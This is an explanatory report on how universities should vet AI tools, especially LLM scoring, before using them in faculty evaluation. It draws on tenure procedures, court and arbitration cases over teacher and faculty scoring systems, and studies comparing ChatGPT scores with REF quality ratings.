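# Due diligence before a university adopts an AI tool to evaluate faculty work

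## How faculty work is evaluated and where AI tools enter

Faculty evaluation is a university's formal judgment of an academic's research, teaching and service. Universities use it in decisions about pay, promotion, permanent posts and, occasionally, dismissal. Traditionally, colleagues read the articles, visited classes and wrote letters. Software can now do parts of this work. An AI evaluation tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or summarizes faculty work for use in a personnel or resource decision. Many newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and produces text, including scores and written assessments, in response to instructions.

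### The stages of an academic career

In the United States, the most frequent evaluation of faculty work is the annual review. The University of New Hampshire's *Procedures and Criteria for Promotion and/or Tenure* (2025) requires the dean and the department chair to give every faculty member without tenure a written assessment by June 30 each year.

Tenure is a lasting appointment that the university can end only on narrow grounds. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the main US faculty association, lists those grounds in *Post-Tenure Review* (1999) as incompetence, malfeasance, failure to perform duties, financial exigency and the closing of a program. AAUP's *Statement on Procedural Standards in the Renewal or Nonrenewal of Faculty Appointments* limits the probationary period before tenure to seven years. At UNH, someone new to full-time academic work normally faces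 the tenure decision by the end of the sixth year. Faculty who are denied tenure work one more year and then leave, so someone wrongly denied tenure loses their job.

Promotion from assistant to associate professor usually comes with tenure. Later promotion to full professor has no deadline at UNH and depends heavily on the candidate's standing in the wider discipline.

Post-tenure review adds a periodic, more formal evaluation to those that tenured faculty already undergo. In January 2026 the Kansas Board of Regents ordered such a review every five years at the state's six public universities, according to HPPR's *Kansas adopts faculty workload, post-tenure review system for public universities*. Faculty who fall short go on an improvement plan, and a second unsatisfactory annual review can lead to dismissal. Greenberg (2026), in *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years*,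 reported that Auburn University's trustees voted unanimously for a six-year cycle.

The AAUP accepts that tenured faculty should be evaluated. It objects when the review lowers the standard for dismissal, or when the university can build its case on loosely prepared reports from earlier years and leave the academic to disprove them. An AI summary generated for a routine annual review, which nobody checked carefully because little depended on it, could likewise be used years later as evidence for dismissal.

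### Who decides

A tenure or promotion case goes through several levels of review. Under the University at Buffalo's *Policies, Procedures, and Criteria for Faculty Personnel Actions*, a case starts in the department, where faculty members evaluate the dossier and vote. At UNH, faculty committees, the chair, the college dean and the provost (the chief academic officer) each add a written opinion, the president makes a recommendation, and the Board of Trustees acts on it. The University of Memphis' *Faculty Handbook* places appeals between the provost's recommendation and the president's.

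The reasoning behind this order appears in AAUP's 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, written jointly with national bodies for universities and for their governing boards. Faculty judge first because scholars in a field have "the chief competence for judging the work of their colleagues". Senior academic officers then review the judgment, and the board departs from it only in rare cases, for compelling reasons that it states in detail. A Kansas regent similarly told HPPR that the board lacked the expertise for scholarly judgments and would hear tenure appeals only on claims about due process.

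An early rejection can keep a case from reaching the later levels of review. Under Ohio University's *Procedures for Tenure and Advancement in Rank and Recommendations for Salary Increases*, a case that the departmental committee turns down needs no further evaluation unless the candidate appeals.

Most people at higher levels of review cannot judge the research directly, so they rely on letters from scholars in the same field at other institutions. Rutgers AAUP-AFT's *University Policies*, a faculty union's guide, suggests that some candidates write two personal statements, one in technical shorthand for these outside experts and one in general terms for internal committees. Many universities keep the letters secret to encourage candor. At UNH, candidates cannot read the evaluations, but they can ask once for a colleague to summarize them without linking views to names, and they can write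 a rebuttal. UNH also accepts only statements that visibly carry the author's full name, so it is not obvious who would sign an assessment that an LLM wrote.

UNH has two kinds of appeal, reviews and grievances. A candidate who thinks an AI tool misread her book would need a review, in which a new panel reconsiders facts and opinions. If she discovers that the committee secretly used a tool, she would probably need to file a grievance, which alleges a breach of procedure or rights.

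### The British case

In the United Kingdom, universities do much of their internal scoring of research for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment that helps determine how much public research money each receives. Under the 2025 guidance for the next round, REF 2029, research outputs make up 55% of a unit's overall profile. The number of outputs equals the unit's staff volume times 2.5, so a unit with a volume of 20 submits 50. The REF assesses units rather than individuals, and no one has to contribute a minimum number of outputs, but each university must choose which ones to submit, under a published code of practice.

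To choose well, a university has to guess how the national panels will score each output. Bournemouth University's *REF mock exercise 2026* (2026) describes a fairly typical method, in which staff can nominate up to five outputs each, reviewers score them, and authors can get feedback. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at the University of Sheffield's former Information School in more detail. Two colleagues read each output, knowing who wrote it, and recommend a score for originality, significance and rigour on the REF's four-point scale. A management team then decides the rating and merges both sets of comments into one report for the author.

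The school uses these ratings to select outputs, not for promotion or appraisal. That separation may be hard to maintain elsewhere. Bournemouth University's *REF Code of Practice consultation is open* (2026) put the university's annual funding from its last REF result at over £6 million. In *Notes arising from UoA33 subject association meetings* (2026), Adlington and Dorney, who lead one of the REF's subject panels, recorded widespread anxiety about how the results would affect jobs and departments. A dean who has to make decisions about staff could easily turn to ratings that were meant only for selecting papers.

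### What the tools do

The oldest type is the dashboard, which counts publications, citations and grants and compares people or departments. Many universities already keep these records in one place. Colley and Stieff announced in *UIC to implement Interfolio faculty information system* that the University of Illinois Chicago would use one system for activity tracking, reporting and tenure review from 2026–27. Their announcement describes record-keeping and does not mention AI, though centralized records would make a scoring tool easier to add later.

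LLM scoring of publications goes further, because the output is a judgment of quality. Langfeldt and colleagues gave three models the REF's instructions for assessors, followed by the request "Score this article" and the article's text. They ran each article 30 times and averaged the scores. LLM scores bunch together, so a single score such as 3.05 means almost nothing until it is ranked against the scores of other articles.

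Other tools would process evidence of teaching, which at UNH already includes student evaluations and syllabi. An LLM can summarize several hundred student comments in a paragraph or check each syllabus against a list of required elements. It can also draft the review letter from the dossier or a colleague's notes. Hirezon (2026), a vendor of personnel software, sells a similar product for hiring: AI summaries that mark which job requirements each applicant meets or misses.

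How much a university must check depends less on the type of tool than on its role. The tool may supply background information, sort cases for closer reading (triage), recommend an outcome, or decide. For example, an LLM that ranks a department's sixty articles could be used in any of these roles.

- As background, two colleagues read all sixty and look at the ranks afterwards. If the LLM has misplaced an article, they have their own reading to set against it. The department needs to know only that the ranks broadly follow quality.
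- As triage, colleagues read just the top forty. Now the department has to know how often a good article lands in the bottom twenty, and whether the same sort of article keeps landing there.
- As a recommendation, the dean receives the line "below the standard for promotion", which the software derives from an author's ranks. A test on articles no longer suffices. The university needs a test on past promotion cases, and some evidence that deans do overrule the tool when it errs.
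- As a decision, a rank below a cut-off ends the case. Every error then falls on a person, with only an appeal to catch it.

Labels such as "triage" can mislead. Langfeldt and colleagues mention a research funder that tried using AI to identify proposals unlikely to win money, while people still made the final decision. At a university where a negative first step closes the file, triage without that safeguard is a final decision for everyone screened out.

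### The case for and the case against

Universities have good reasons to want help evaluating faculty work. The reading takes a great deal of skilled time, and post-tenure review adds to it. In the REF, every article gets at least two evaluations, one from its own university and one from the national assessors. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and Langfeldt and colleagues trace the interest in automated scoring partly to long debates about the cost, burden and variability of peer review. A Kansas official told HPPR that one aim of the new policies was to make evaluation less subjective. United Educators' *Good Practice in Tenure Evaluation*, from an insurer of educational institutions, treats consistency among candidates as a basic requirement, so software that applies the same instructions to every file is appealing. Hirezon advertises a 30–40% cut in committees' review time,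 but its announcement cites no published test of that figure.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports better evidence from Harvard, where Gary King and Steven Worthington run a service that pays scholars to review colleagues' draft papers. They took 134 of those human reviews and generated an AI review to match each. An AI judge preferred the AI review every time, and three former journal editors, who compared ten random pairs, preferred it in 87% of their judgments. The results surprised King and Worthington. The preprint has not yet passed peer review, and ten pairs is a small sample. The study also concerns advice on drafts, which, unlike a tenure letter, a scholar is free to ignore. The result is a fair argument for AI feedback before submission, but a much weaker one for using AI to judge careers.

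Faculty members' first objection is that evaluating their work takes expert judgment. The Sheffield study gives this some support. LLM scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, but the correlation was about as strong when the LLM had only the title and abstract as when it had the full text, which led Langfeldt and colleagues to call the scores guesses rather than evaluations. The human reviewers' reports were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field. The reviewers wrote that one article's results might be useful locally but hardly beyond, while a report by Google's Gemini credited the same article with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Authors present their own topics as important, and an LLM has little besides the paper itself to check that against.

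A committee that pastes letters from a tenure file into a commercial chatbot may breach confidentiality, because the writers believed their letters would stay private. This risk can be managed with effort. Langfeldt and colleagues obtained each author's permission and used only services that guaranteed not to train AI models on the material.

Academic freedom is the broadest worry. The AAUP argued in 1999 that frequent formal review pushes scholars toward safe, quick projects. An AI tool that predictably favors certain kinds of work could increase that pressure, since everyone could write to suit it. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews may draw research toward conventional conclusions, and King asked Times Higher Education whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science.

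Much of the resistance is about control more than the technology. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) ends with a call for academic workers to control technology that affects their employment. Ferguson (2026) put that call at the front of an issue of the association's magazine, in *From the Editor*. A newer AAUP report, covered in The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026), includes complaints about limited faculty input into technology purchases. Experts told Higher Ed Dive's *How to navigate AI adoption* that faculty do not necessarily oppose AI but want a part in the discussion. These sources discuss AI on campus in general, so they indicate how faculty feel about it but don't establish what they think of evaluation tools.

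### Terms for judging a tool

*Validity* is how well a score reflects the quality its users take it to measure. A chemist's citation count is a somewhat valid measure of her influence on other chemists, but not a valid measure of her teaching.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same work agree. If two colleagues give the same article a 2 and a 4, their scores have low reliability. High reliability alone does not make scores useful. Software that gave every article a 3 would be perfectly reliable but useless for choosing among candidates.

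*Bias* is a systematic error that favors or disfavors a group, field, topic or style. Langfeldt and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs gave lower scores to papers with short abstracts. A scholar whose journals limit abstracts to three lines would be scored slightly lower every time, and averaging more runs would not correct the error.

*Human oversight* means review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reject the tool's output. A dean from another discipline who receives forty AI summaries the night before a deadline has the authority but little of the information, time or competence.

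*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a committee member who has doubts about an article might set those doubts aside after seeing a high score from an AI tool.

*Disclosure* means telling the faculty under evaluation and the people who decide their cases that the university uses a tool, how it works and what it produced. Art (2024), writing as general counsel of Williams College, advised its department chairs in *Principles and Good Practices for Reappointment and Promotion Evaluation* that changing standards without clear and timely notice could be fundamentally unfair. Adding an AI score in the fifth year of a six-year probation would be such a change.

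*Accountability* is the duty of a named person or body to justify a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. At UNH, the dean must give the reasons for a negative recommendation. "The software ranked the candidate low" is a reason only if the dean can explain and defend the ranking. The vendor may know how the tool works, but the university, as the deployer, makes the decision.

A university considering a tool has to ask whether it works for the particular decision it will inform. This requires validation, which means testing before use whether the tool's output supports that decision. The university also has to ask what it must disclose, to whom, and how early the candidate needs the information for it to be useful. Finally, it has to ask which person or office will answer for the result when a candidate challenges it.

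## Disputes over scoring systems used on teachers and faculty

Schools and universities scored their staff with formulas, surveys and databases long before LLMs existed. Some of those systems were challenged in court, in arbitration or at faculty meetings, where each side had to produce evidence. A university can learn from the records how particular scores went wrong and what persuaded a tribunal to reject them. The records can't be used to estimate how often scores go wrong, because a system that works gives nobody a reason to sue and professors can't complain about bad scores they never hear of.

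Most of the cases involve simpler statistics than today's AI. The teacher scores in Houston and New York came from statistical models of test results, Ryerson University averaged survey answers, and the company Academic Analytics counts publications and grants. LLMs and chatbots appear only in the disputes of 2025 and 2026 in Texas, California and Estonia. No university in those disputes used an LLM to score an individual professor.

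### Houston's secret formula

In 2011–12 the Houston Independent School District began judging schoolteachers partly by a value-added model, a statistical method that estimates a teacher's effect from the growth in students' test scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the calculation in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS, a software company, compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and used the ratio to assign the teacher one of five ratings. A ratio of −1.99 meant "below" and −2.01 meant "well below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

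For two years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on progress toward that goal. In court, the district argued that nobody lost a job on the score alone. But four teachers had received letters saying the school board had accepted the superintendent's recommendation to terminate them for poor student progress or growth "as reflected by value-added scores".

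The district never audited the scores or hired anyone else to do so. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. Teachers received general explanations of the method and a list of their own students. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. Correcting a single score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

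The union and nine teachers sued. Their successful argument concerned procedural due process, the constitutional requirement that a government body follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person has a legal right to, in this case a job under contract. The court listed what a teacher facing dismissal must get at a minimum:

- the cause, in enough detail to show any error in it
- the names and testimony of the witnesses against her
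- a meaningful chance to be heard within a reasonable time
- a tribunal with some academic expertise and apparent impartiality

The judge, Stephen Smith, took this list from earlier cases, including one against the University of Texas at El Paso, so it is not limited to schools.

Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples tested independently because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned those dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is a settled method, while the district itself admitted that scholars were still arguing about value-added scores. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm makes due process impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it for such decisions, and he did not order SAS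 to reveal its secrets.

The ruling was on summary judgment, a request to decide claims without a trial. Smith allowed the due process claim to go forward, but no trial followed.

Smith rejected the teachers' other claims. To their argument that the scores bore no rational relation to the goal of effective teaching, he answered that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. He also found the policy clear enough, since teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs. The last claim was that supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the software's scores. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found that the facts were in dispute but that the complaint did not fit equal protection law. If the claim was true, the supervisors'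 ratings were no longer independent evidence.

A professor at a public university might therefore have a better chance of challenging her score by showing that she cannot check it than by showing that it is crude. In the settlement, the district agreed not to terminate teachers based on scores that remained unverifiable and paid $237,000 in legal fees (Education Week, 2017). AFT, the national teachers' union, said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement would still allow a score that teachers can verify.

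### A drop from 14 to 1 in New York

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. The state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20 for 2012–13, which meant "effective", and a score of 1 the next year, which meant "ineffective". New York used student growth percentiles, which rank a student's progress against that of similar students. Education Week (2016) noted that this was not strictly a value-added model.

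Lederman's classes did about equally well in both years. In the first, 68.75% of her students met the state standard in English, and the same share did in math. In the second, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in math, against a state average of 31%. Her experts told the court that nobody outside had peer-reviewed the model, and that they knew of no published research supporting scores based on one year of tests. The state offered her no way to appeal.

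The state answered that high achievement is not the same as growth. Of Lederman's 32 students, 26 had progressed less than similar students elsewhere. An economist at the firm that built the model picked the 100 teachers whose students most resembled hers. Only three of them received the lowest rating, so having strong students did not by itself lead to that rating. But small mistakes by high-scoring students could still result in a low growth score. One student answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, and scored 377 when the model had predicted 399. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that student.

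In *Decision, Order and Judgment* (2016), Judge McDonough threw out Lederman's score as arbitrary and capricious, meaning it lacked a sound basis in reason or the facts. He cited bias against teachers whose students score very high or very low, the small size of Lederman's class, the difficulty strong students have in showing growth, and the score's unexplained fall from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the state had fixed the share of teachers in each rating beforehand, so seven percent would be rated "ineffective" even if every student in the state improved dramatically.

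McDonough did not rule on the model as a whole because he considered that question moot. By then the state had imposed a four-year suspension on its use in employment decisions and created an appeals process. Lederman's next score was back in the "effective" range.

Judge Smith considered whether teachers could check that the software had calculated their scores correctly, and he left the quality of the scores mostly to the district. Judge McDonough considered whether one teacher's score made sense. Although the state could explain its method in general, it lost because it could not explain her score. A university that buys a tool with a well-documented method could be in the same position when a professor asks why her rating fell.

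### Student surveys at Ryerson University

Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, asked students to rate their instructors on a numbered scale. Question 15 asked whether the instructor had been effective overall. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018), faculty traditionally used the answers to this question and comparisons to averages to demonstrate their teaching ability. The system used ordinary arithmetic, without AI or a hidden formula.

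The university had years of warning that its student survey scores were in doubt. *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (Farr, 2018) reports that the union had raised the surveys in bargaining since 2003 and filed a formal grievance in 2009. A joint committee and a pilot project failed to settle the dispute, according to CAUT, the national body for Canadian faculty unions.

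In 2018 the arbitrator William Kaplan considered reports that faculty organizations had commissioned from two experts at the University of California, Berkeley. AUNBT's *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), from a faculty union in New Brunswick, summarizes both reports. Richard Freishtat, who directed Berkeley's teaching center, reviewed research in which students gave lower ratings to women, racial minorities and non-native speakers of English, and in which instructors' age and attractiveness also affected ratings.

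The statistician Philip Stark objected to averaging students' ratings of instructors. Answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" have an order, but nobody knows the distance between them. The numbers attached to them are only labels, and Stark wrote that averaging them makes no more sense than averaging postal codes. If every student in one class gives the instructor a 3 and another class splits evenly between 1 and 5, both instructors average 3, even though half of the second class is deeply unhappy and the other half delighted.

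Kaplan called the surveys "imperfect at best and downright biased and unreliable at worst" as a measure of teaching effectiveness. He noted that the evidence was largely uncontested. A university that had tested its own survey and could defend the results might have done better.

Kaplan allowed tenure and promotion committees to keep using the surveys as evidence of students' experience, but not of how effective the teaching was. Ryerson had to drop Question 15, replace numbers with letters, and show the response rate and how many students gave each answer. It also had to train deans and committees in the surveys' biases and, unless the union agreed to a substitute, stop using the online version in face-to-face courses taught by probationary faculty. OCUFA's *Significant arbitration decision on use of student questionnaires for teaching evaluation* reports that Kaplan favored teaching dossiers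 and visits by colleagues as evidence of effectiveness. StFXAUT's *Student Evaluations* (2018), another union bulletin, quotes his view that teaching probably can't be measured precisely, and that this does not excuse relying too heavily on the surveys.

Students' experience is hard to separate from effective teaching. Toronto Metropolitan University told committees they could still use the surveys to learn whether assignments and course materials had improved students' understanding, which is close to asking whether the teaching worked. The university acknowledged that the union read the award differently. The union's president told The Eyeopener (2018), the student newspaper, that he was disappointed to see the surveys continue at all. Committees also had to ignore averages already in old files and any conclusions earlier reviewers had drawn from them.

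Kaplan's orders applied only to Ryerson, though AUNBT reports that Western University's new collective agreement adopted a similar limit within months. The expert evidence applies more widely, including to LLM summaries of student comments. These summaries rely on the same students' opinions and do not show how many students held each view.

### Academic Analytics

Two anthropologists founded Academic Analytics, which released its first database in 2005. The company counts professors' books, articles, citations, federal grants and awards so that universities can compare their departments with those at other universities. One founder, Lawrence Martin, told Inside Higher Ed in 2006 that he was wary of selling data on individuals to administrators who might "hand out pink slips without thinking". The company later sold such data because customers asked for it.

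Rutgers University signed a four-year contract in 2013 for $492,500. A spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that Rutgers had first reviewed the competing products intensively and found that none matched the accuracy and scope of the one it chose. Professors, who were best placed to find errors, had no part in the review and said they had learned of the contract informally. The contract restricted access to the database to people whose jobs involved making strategic decisions and evaluating productivity.

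David Hughes, an anthropologist who led the faculty union, eventually saw his own profile. It credited him with three articles in a period when he had written one, and it undercounted his other publications. Yolanda Martínez-San Miguel, a professor of Latino and Caribbean studies, thought the company's algorithm undervalued the interdisciplinary and Spanish-language journals in which she published. She was already a full professor and worried more about younger scholars, who might avoid such journals. By default, the company also gave no credit to co-principal investigators on grants.

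Julia Carpenter-Hubin, an Ohio State administrator on the company's advisory board, told Inside Higher Ed that a university's data could be 99% correct overall but only 50% correct for one person. For example, if 50 professors have 20 entries each, ten errors leave the database 99% correct, but if all ten are in one professor's profile, half of her record is wrong. Carpenter-Hubin would allow the data to fill a promotion file automatically only if the professor could review and edit it. The same caution would apply to a vendor's overall accuracy figure for an LLM that summarizes dossiers.

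Georgetown University compared the company's data with faculty CVs, the check that professors at Rutgers wanted. Its *Documenting the Scholarly Product of Academics* reported that grants from non-federal sources were missing and that one professor's profile included articles by someone with a similar name. The provost decided to drop the subscription, according to a passage quoted by UO Matters, a blog about the University of Oregon. After reviewing the data with the company, the provost softened the criticism. Georgetown's *A Follow Up to Examining Academic Analytics Data for Georgetown Faculty* attributed most of the discrepancies to the kinds of work the company covers, the dates of its data and the timing of faculty hires. This suggests that the company was less careless than it first appeared, but its data still understate the record of a professor whose grants come from private foundations,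 even if the company left them out by design.

The Rutgers chancellor said the Academic Analytics contract cost about as much per year as one midlevel analyst, who could never gather comparable information on hundreds of universities. The university described the database as one measure among many. The company's other founder, Anthony Olejniczak, told Inside Higher Ed that its records were more complete than other indexes and that much of the opposition came from discomfort with being measured. He also said some information had to stay proprietary for the business to survive. The company invites faculty to report errors and says it investigates them immediately, but professors can report only the errors they can see.

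The faculty of the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences voted in December 2015 against using Academic Analytics data in tenure and promotion decisions. In 2016 the Graduate School faculty voted 114 to 2 against using it to divide resources or shape the faculty, and demanded to see their own profiles. The chancellor promised faculty a way to review and correct their profiles, and a committee to monitor the database. Higher Ed Dive reported that the Faculty Council at the University of Texas at Austin recommended against using the company's data for promotion, tenure, pay or curriculum. Faculty access has improved in some places. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, asks professors in *What is Academic Analytics?* to check their profiles for needed edits.

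These disputes showed that individual records contained errors, but not that anyone lost a job because of one. Even a critical account by Rutgers faculty, Academe Blog's *Concerns over Academic Analytics at Rutgers* (2015), said the data seemed to have had very little impact there so far. The New Brunswick Faculty Council's *Report and Resolution on Use of Academic Analytics* says that many at Rutgers did not know how the university collected and used their data. They could not easily have found out whether an error had affected a decision about them.

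### Course audits in Texas

In autumn 2025, Texas A&M University System staff began testing OpenAI's LLM software as a way to search the syllabi and course descriptions of 12 universities. The chancellor and regents had promised an audit after conservative outrage over a lesson on gender identity. The outrage also led to a professor's firing and a university president's resignation.

On September 25, Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she slightly reworded the question, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune. She suggested to colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or the staff needed to refine their requests. A senior technology official warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not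 eliminate.

Experts told the Tribune that LLMs generate likely text and do not analyze courses, so small changes in wording change the answer. The request was also vague, since two careful people could disagree about whether to count a survey of modern novels that spends one week on feminist criticism. A proper test would define what counts, ask faculty to classify a sample of courses, and compare their answers with the tool's answers to several wordings of the same question. Castillo's emails describe one official trying out the tool. The Tribune gives no figures for the differing counts, so the size of the error is unknown.

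At a board meeting that autumn, before the test, a vice chancellor told the regents that AI-assisted tools would examine courses under "consistent, evidence-based criteria". Castillo failed to get that consistency. A spokesperson for the system told The Texas Tribune that people, not software, would make any decisions, and that staff were testing the prompts for accuracy and repeatability. Those checks are sensible, but Martin Peterson, a Texas A&M philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, said that nobody had asked for the faculty's views, including those of the university's own AI council. Peterson opposes the audit in general but is somewhat open to such a tool if the university does its "homework" first.

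Castillo also planned to give staff the search terms by phone or in person instead of by email. Without the exact wording, a professor whose course the tool flagged could not repeat the search, much as the Houston teachers could not recalculate their scores. The audit covered courses rather than people, but on the day of that meeting the regents barred professors from teaching material outside the approved syllabus, so search results could plausibly end up in a personnel file.

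In October 2025, Texas State University administrators flagged 280 courses and told faculty to revise titles, descriptions and learning outcomes to remove wording that the university did not consider neutral. They supplied a prompt that told an AI writing assistant to identify any language that signaled advocacy and to write three alternatives without it. An LLM given this prompt may well find advocacy in a harmless sentence, because the prompt does little to encourage the answer that there is none. The university declined to explain how it chose the courses, so it is unclear whether AI was used to flag them.

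Faculty who did not finish by December 10 risked losing the course from the spring schedule. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who led the campus AAUP chapter, thought this pressure might have pushed some colleagues to use the AI assistant. Both universities' reviews were still under way when the Tribune reported on them.

### Bots at Sacramento State

In 2025 the California Faculty Association complained to the state labor board about several AI projects at California State University, Sacramento, according to CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*. No AI tool had yet evaluated faculty there. The campus's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, had asked professors for their syllabi and course materials to build tutoring bots. The union said he had also made a bot that interpreted the union's contract, sometimes wrongly, and one that offered students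 mental health support. Cal State denied that any bot had done counseling work, and Sidorkin said he had only recommended ChatGPT to students who could not find a counselor.

The union mainly argued that the university had to negotiate before it handed union members' work to software. Whether anyone had tested the tools was a lesser issue. About 18 professors sent Sidorkin their materials on the first day, before campus leaders told him to retract the request. Sidorkin called the union's charges a mistake that made its members look like Luddites.

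In a March 2026 settlement, Sacramento State agreed not to introduce "autonomous programs or bots with the primary purpose of" doing union members' work or evaluating faculty without first meeting and conferring with the union. The evaluation clause is preventive, since nothing in CalMatters' account suggests the campus had a bot that evaluated faculty.

The settlement gives the union a chance to be heard early, which faculty at Rutgers never got, but it gives the union no veto and sets no standard of accuracy for tools. Its wording also leaves gaps. For example, Cal State supplies ChatGPT to all its faculty, and a department chair could paste a colleague's dossier into it and ask for a summary. The chair would arguably not be using an autonomous bot, and evaluating faculty is not ChatGPT's primary purpose, so the summary could influence a tenure vote without the university having to consult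 the union.

### The Estonian funding trial

The Estonian Research Council began by testing an LLM on grant proposals that had already been evaluated, so the LLM could not affect their results. In November 2026 it was comparing the LLM's assessments with those of the human experts. The trial concerns grants rather than faculty posts, but grants count in most tenure cases and the method would suit either.

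Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research, told the council that its letter to researchers did not make clear what kind of trial this was, what task the AI would do or how the council would judge the results. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that she also asked where the council would process unpublished ideas and whether the AI would treat different fields and unconventional proposals fairly. She pointed out that human experts declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations, whereas it is hard to know what an AI assessment is based on. If an AI assessment influenced a funding decision, an applicant might struggle to challenge it.

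Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, answered some of this. She said the trial used only projects whose lead researchers had checked with their teams and found no objections. The LLMs ran in closed environments, and the council had chosen them because systems developed specifically for Estonia performed considerably worse. She said the trial would examine the risk to original ideas, among other things, and the council hoped for first conclusions before Christmas. In her reported answers, she did not say who would be responsible for an AI assessment or how an applicant could contest one.

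A university that copied the council's design would share two of its limits. The design measures accuracy by agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong. If they undervalued an unusual proposal, an LLM that agrees with them repeats their mistake, and one that disagrees looks inaccurate. The trial also cannot test Moora's worry that researchers will begin writing for the algorithm, because the applicants wrote these proposals for human readers.

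## Tests of AI scores for accuracy, stability and bias

The Estonian trial compares an LLM's assessments with those of human experts. Other studies have made the same kind of comparison for about 100,000 journal articles that universities submitted to REF 2021, the last completed round of the UK assessment. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, wrote or co-wrote most of these studies, and several reuse the same ChatGPT scores. His studies are therefore more like repeated analyses of one experiment than independent confirmations, which makes the few studies by other groups especially useful.

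### How the comparison works

A researcher gives an LLM the REF's written criteria and an article, usually just its title and abstract, and asks for a score on the four-point scale. Because the same request can produce different scores, she averages several, often five or thirty. She calculates the correlation between these averages and the experts' scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Most of the studies use a rank correlation, which compares only how the two sets of scores rank the articles.

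Expert scores for individual articles are hard to get. At least two specialists scored every REF article, but the REF destroyed those scores and published only how many of a department's outputs reached each level. Researchers therefore give each article its department's average score. If 90% of a department's articles earned a 4 and 10% earned a 3, they give every article a 3.9.

*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) explains that this substitute lowers the measured correlation because it gives a department's best and worst articles the same value. A higher correlation with the substitute still points to a higher correlation with the real scores, as long as the LLM does not favor some departments for reasons other than quality. The method can therefore show which of two LLMs is better, but not how accurate either is.

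### What the agreement studies found

Attempts to automate REF scores began before LLMs. In a pilot on REF 2021, researchers trained conventional machine-learning programs to predict the scores of individual articles, partly from citation data. According to *Evaluating research quality with large language models*, the correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from almost zero (0.028) in Art and Design to 0.562 in Clinical Medicine.

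Thelwall and Yaghi (2025), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, tested a small version of ChatGPT on up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 fields. The correlations between ChatGPT scores and departments' REF results were generally positive and tended to be stronger in the physical and health sciences. Clinical Medicine, where the older programs had done best, was the exception. *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* describes the correlation there as small and negative, so departments with better REF results had slightly lower ChatGPT scores. A university that relied on an average across fields would have missed this.

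Thelwall (2026) repeated the test with three versions of ChatGPT (*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*). Averaging the scores from all three produced the best ranking. In studies of this kind, the scores correlate weakly to moderately with expert judgment, depending on the field.

Even with weak to moderate correlations, LLM scores may still be better than what universities use now. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) compared citation rates with quality scores for 87,739 articles and found correlations from 0.1 to 0.5. Thelwall and Mohammadi report that ChatGPT's scores matched the REF substitute more closely than citations did in most fields. An LLM can also score an article too new to have been cited, which is an advantage for a tenure candidate whose best work is recent. A committee that already counts citations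 can't reject LLM scores just because they are imperfect.

Thelwall and Mohammadi also tested 13 models on 2,780 health and life science articles. Medium-sized models that anyone can download did about as well as the smaller commercial ones, so a university could run a scoring tool on its own computers without sending unpublished work or personnel files to an outside company. Thelwall scored all 2,780 articles himself to check the departmental averages. His scores are independent of the REF, but they are one person's opinion, and he is not an expert in any of the six fields.

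The Sheffield study by Langfeldt and colleagues comes closest to what a university would do, because it used a department's own ratings of 58 articles rather than a proxy for them. The LLM scores correlated moderately with these ratings overall, less strongly for Gemini than for ChatGPT, but the sample was too small to establish which model or type of input worked best. The articles all came from one field, and staff had put them forward as their best work. Langfeldt and colleagues concluded that the scores were not good enough to replace reviewers. They suggested using them instead to break ties between articles that reviewers had rated equally, and to pick out articles for another human reading when the LLM and the reviewers disagree.

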